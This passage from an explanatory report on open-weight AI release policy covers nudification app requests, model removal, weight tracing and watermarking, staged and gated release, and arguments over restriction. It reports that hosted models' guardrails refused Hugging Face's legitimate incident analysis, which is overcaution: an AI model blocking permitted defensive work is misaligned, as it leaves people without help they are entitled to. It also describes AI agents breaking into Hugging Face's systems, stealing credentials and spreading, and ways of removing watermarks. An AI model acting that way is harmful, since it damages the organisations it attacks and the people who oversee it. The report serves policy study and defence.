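The researchers then set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week, they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A language model classified 73% as sexual, and 83% of those (about 655 requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the submitted picture. About 53 requests targeted a minor.

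Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound, because they hadn't advertised their apps for sexual images. It could also be too high. The figure is a share of requests, and a person who gets an error message may reword the request and try again. People refused by other services may also go from app to app until one works. Even so, several hundred such requests in a week, to apps with no reputation, are strong evidence that filters on popular apps would have many requests to block.

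Hugging Face could require every image app on its servers to include a filter. This would prevent visitors who have only a phone from running the model without one, though anyone with a suitable graphics processor could still download the model and run it unfiltered. The EU's ban on nudification apps, which applies from 2 December 2026, also gives the company a legal reason to act.

### Why copies survive a removal

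When a hub deletes a model, it deletes only the file on its own servers. Copies on other people's machines are unaffected, and those machines never need to contact the hub again. The bookkeeping firm's agent would keep working even if every hub removed gpt-oss-120b.

Any of those copies can also go back online. Civitai announced its ban in May 2025 and gave uploaders a short time before removing their models. According to 404 Media, users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Warning uploaders is fair to those who have broken no rule, but in this case it also gave users time to copy the models.

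Even if a hub removes a popular model without warning, it will probably be too late. If 200 people have already downloaded the model and each has a 1% chance of uploading it again, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. A hub can block exact copies by comparing hashes, but this method doesn't catch altered ones.

Closing an account would at least make the uploader start again. In June 2026, Transformer reported in *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* that most of the users it had identified a year earlier still seemed to have their accounts, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content.

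Removal still deters casual users, because a copy on an obscure site may be slow to download, mislabelled or infected. Removal works best in the first hours after an upload, so a hub that checks models before publishing them would achieve more than one that waits for reports.

### Tracing a model after release

If a harmful model turns up online, investigators may want to know where it came from. Retraining usually moves a model's weights only slightly, so a variant stays close to its base model. With θ for the full list of a model's weights, one simple measure of the distance is

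D = ‖θ(variant) − θ(base)‖ ÷ ‖θ(base)‖,

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squares. A copy scores 0. Two models of the same design that different companies trained from scratch score about 1.4, because their weights are practically unrelated. If the bookkeeping firm's retrained model scored 0.01 against gpt-oss-120b, nobody would seriously doubt its origin. Tse and colleagues describe work that uses inferred family relationships to map public models into a searchable atlas, which could help a hub find the descendants of a model it has banned.

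A developer can also mark a model before release so that it can be identified later. A watermark in the weights is a pattern of tiny adjustments that only someone with a secret key can detect. A fingerprint is a response the model is trained to give to a secret prompt, and an investigator can test for it through a chat window without having the model file. Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat both base-model tracing and weight watermarks with some effort, but that these methods still make anonymous misuse harder.

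These methods can identify a model but not its owner. Millions of people have downloaded the same weights, so a match with gpt-oss-120b doesn't show that the bookkeeping firm is running it. To identify the owner, the developer would have to give each recipient a slightly different copy, which is possible for a few hundred vetted customers but not for a public download.

Marks on the output are meant to show that a particular model produced a text or picture. In one common method for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the runtime makes tokens from the favoured half a little more likely. Ordinary text draws about equally on both. If g of n tokens come from the favoured half, a detector computes

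z = (g − n/2) ÷ √(n/4).

If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, z is 4.2, a score unmarked text would reach less than once in 50,000 times. A 60-token email with the same 65% share has a z of only 2.3, which unmarked text reaches more than 1% of the time. A mail company that blocked every message scoring that high would block a lot of legitimate mail.

When a provider hosts the model, the customer cannot access the step that marks the model's output. On the bookkeeping firm's server, that step is part of the runtime, and the firm can use a runtime without it. Developers have tried training the mark into the weights instead, but according to Tse and colleagues, owners can remove it by retraining or editing the model. Output marks are therefore most useful for studying how AI-generated content spreads among people who have no reason to hide its origin. Even a perfect mark on the email to the 340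 customers would prove only that an AI wrote it, and an AI also writes the firm's honest emails.

### Choosing how to release a model

The developer has the most control before anyone else has a copy of the weights. It can publish them all at once, publish them in stages, give them only to approved applicants, or keep some or all of the system on its own servers.

According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages: vetted partners tested it, then Z.ai opened access through its own service, and on 25 August 2026 it published the weights, three days before its own deadline. Each stage gives defenders time to fix flaws that the model can find, and lets the developer stop if the tests go badly. Once the weights are public, the developer has no more control than if it had published them on the first day.

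Under gated access, people have to apply for the weights. If the developer checks identities, it knows who has a copy, which raises the chance of tracing misuse (p in the deterrence condition). Gating stops restricting access once one recipient leaks the file. A gate on a hub can also provide almost no protection. The stripped GLM-5.3 that remained on Hugging Face in November was gated, but Stokel-Walker reports only that users had to accept conditions.

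A developer can also withhold part of a model. Tse and colleagues describe research that trains selected abilities into separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the public release. For example, the developer might publish a general model and keep a module for advanced biology on its own server, where it could check who was asking. Owners would keep most benefits of a local model but would have to send their advanced biology questions to the developer. Researchers have shown that this training method works only at small scale so far. Withholding modules also wouldn't help against the fraudulent email, because writing it takes no special ability.

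Tse and colleagues choose among these options by sorting models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights in full if the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has stripped or retrained the model. The developer should restrict or stage the release if the risk is tolerable only with further measures, and suspend it if the model crosses a red line.

### The case for holding back the most capable models

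Toh and Jain argue that the public should not be able to download the most capable models. They would leave small teaching models completely open, ask for registration and identity checks as capability rises, and reserve frontier systems for vetted organisations, which would use them through a server or another controlled arrangement. Regulators, not developers, would run the scheme.

Their main argument is that a developer's safety evaluation covers only the weights as released, but the public ends up using many modified versions. People retrain the weights, merge them with other models and connect them to tools, and nobody has to evaluate the results. This hardly matters for a weak model, because even the worst version can't do much damage. But the developer of a very capable model is vouching for later versions that could do serious damage and can't be tested because they don't exist yet.

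Publishing a model is also irreversible, while a developer that was too cautious can still publish later. Even someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely therefore has a reason to wait if a few months of testing would reveal more about the risk.

Toh and Jain's scheme is hard to apply to local agents. It assigns a system to the highest tier indicated by any of four measures, one of which is autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 4. The bookkeeping firm's agent is at level 2 while its approval prompt is on, because it carries out plans with human checkpoints. Without the prompt, the agent is probably at level 3, which moves it closer to the frontier tier. The firm can turn the prompt off years after downloading the model, so a regulator would have to classify the model by the most autonomous wrapper that anyone might build around it.

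Another objection is that withholding a model achieves nothing if an equally capable one is already public. Tse and colleagues accept that releasing it would then add minimal risk, but warn that small additions compound. If each new release gave a malicious user 5% more help than the best model already available, the tenth would give 63% more than the best model available at the start, and no single developer would seem responsible.

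Restraint by one company also does little if its competitors don't share it. Özcan and colleagues point out that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can freely release a similar one after minimal evaluation. They propose common standards that tie openness to demonstrated safety. In 2024, according to Toh and Jain, the US government's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor them and act. That judgement predates models with anything like GLM-5.3's hacking skill, so it is now weak evidence for or against restrictions.

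### The case against restriction

Gomes argues that restricting open weights without offering an alternative moves people to unofficial copies, smuggled chips and providers in other countries, where nobody can watch them. Gomes cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their employer had banned. Another example Gomes gives is DeepSeek's R1, a strong open-weight model that a Chinese company produced despite American limits on chip exports.

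The survey shows that people ignore workplace bans on tools that are easily available, but nobody can download a model that hasn't been published. R1 is a more relevant example. If only American developers kept their weights private, owners could download Chinese models, and American regulators would have less influence over how those models were tested. Displacement therefore depends on whether someone else publishes a comparable model, which at present usually happens.

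Gomes leaves open the possibility that restriction sometimes works. Subsidised access to monitored cloud services could keep more people where auditors can see them, though not those set on avoiding oversight. But restriction would leave the many countries that can't train such models dependent on a few foreign companies, which is one reason Gomes prefers hardware controls.

Providers' guardrails can also hinder defenders who can't run a capable model themselves. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. The company first tried to use hosted models to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because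 they contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. This analysis didn't require sending attack data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had been involved in the attack (Fortune, 2026). Ng (2026) concludes in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that open models make defence easier and so increase safety. A closed model that its developer was testing had caused the damage, other closed models had refused to help, and an open model had completed the task. Ng accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but wants more emphasis on responsible use than on making the tool itself safe.

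The incident is good evidence that guardrails checking only text can block legitimate users, because a log full of attack commands looks the same whether an investigator or an attacker submits it. The incident is weaker evidence for publishing weights to everyone. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", although its business depends on open models. GLM-5.2 was useful here partly because it had few limits, and attackers can download it as easily as defenders.

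A provider could have avoided the refusals by verifying Hugging Face's identity and relaxing the guardrails for its investigators. Hugging Face would still have had to send the stolen credentials to another company and, unless it had applied beforehand, get approval in the middle of an attack. A gated download would have solved both problems for a company with its own processors and security staff. The bookkeeping firm has no security staff and might not think to apply until after a break-in, so it would be much more likely to have a suitable model ready if anyone could download one.
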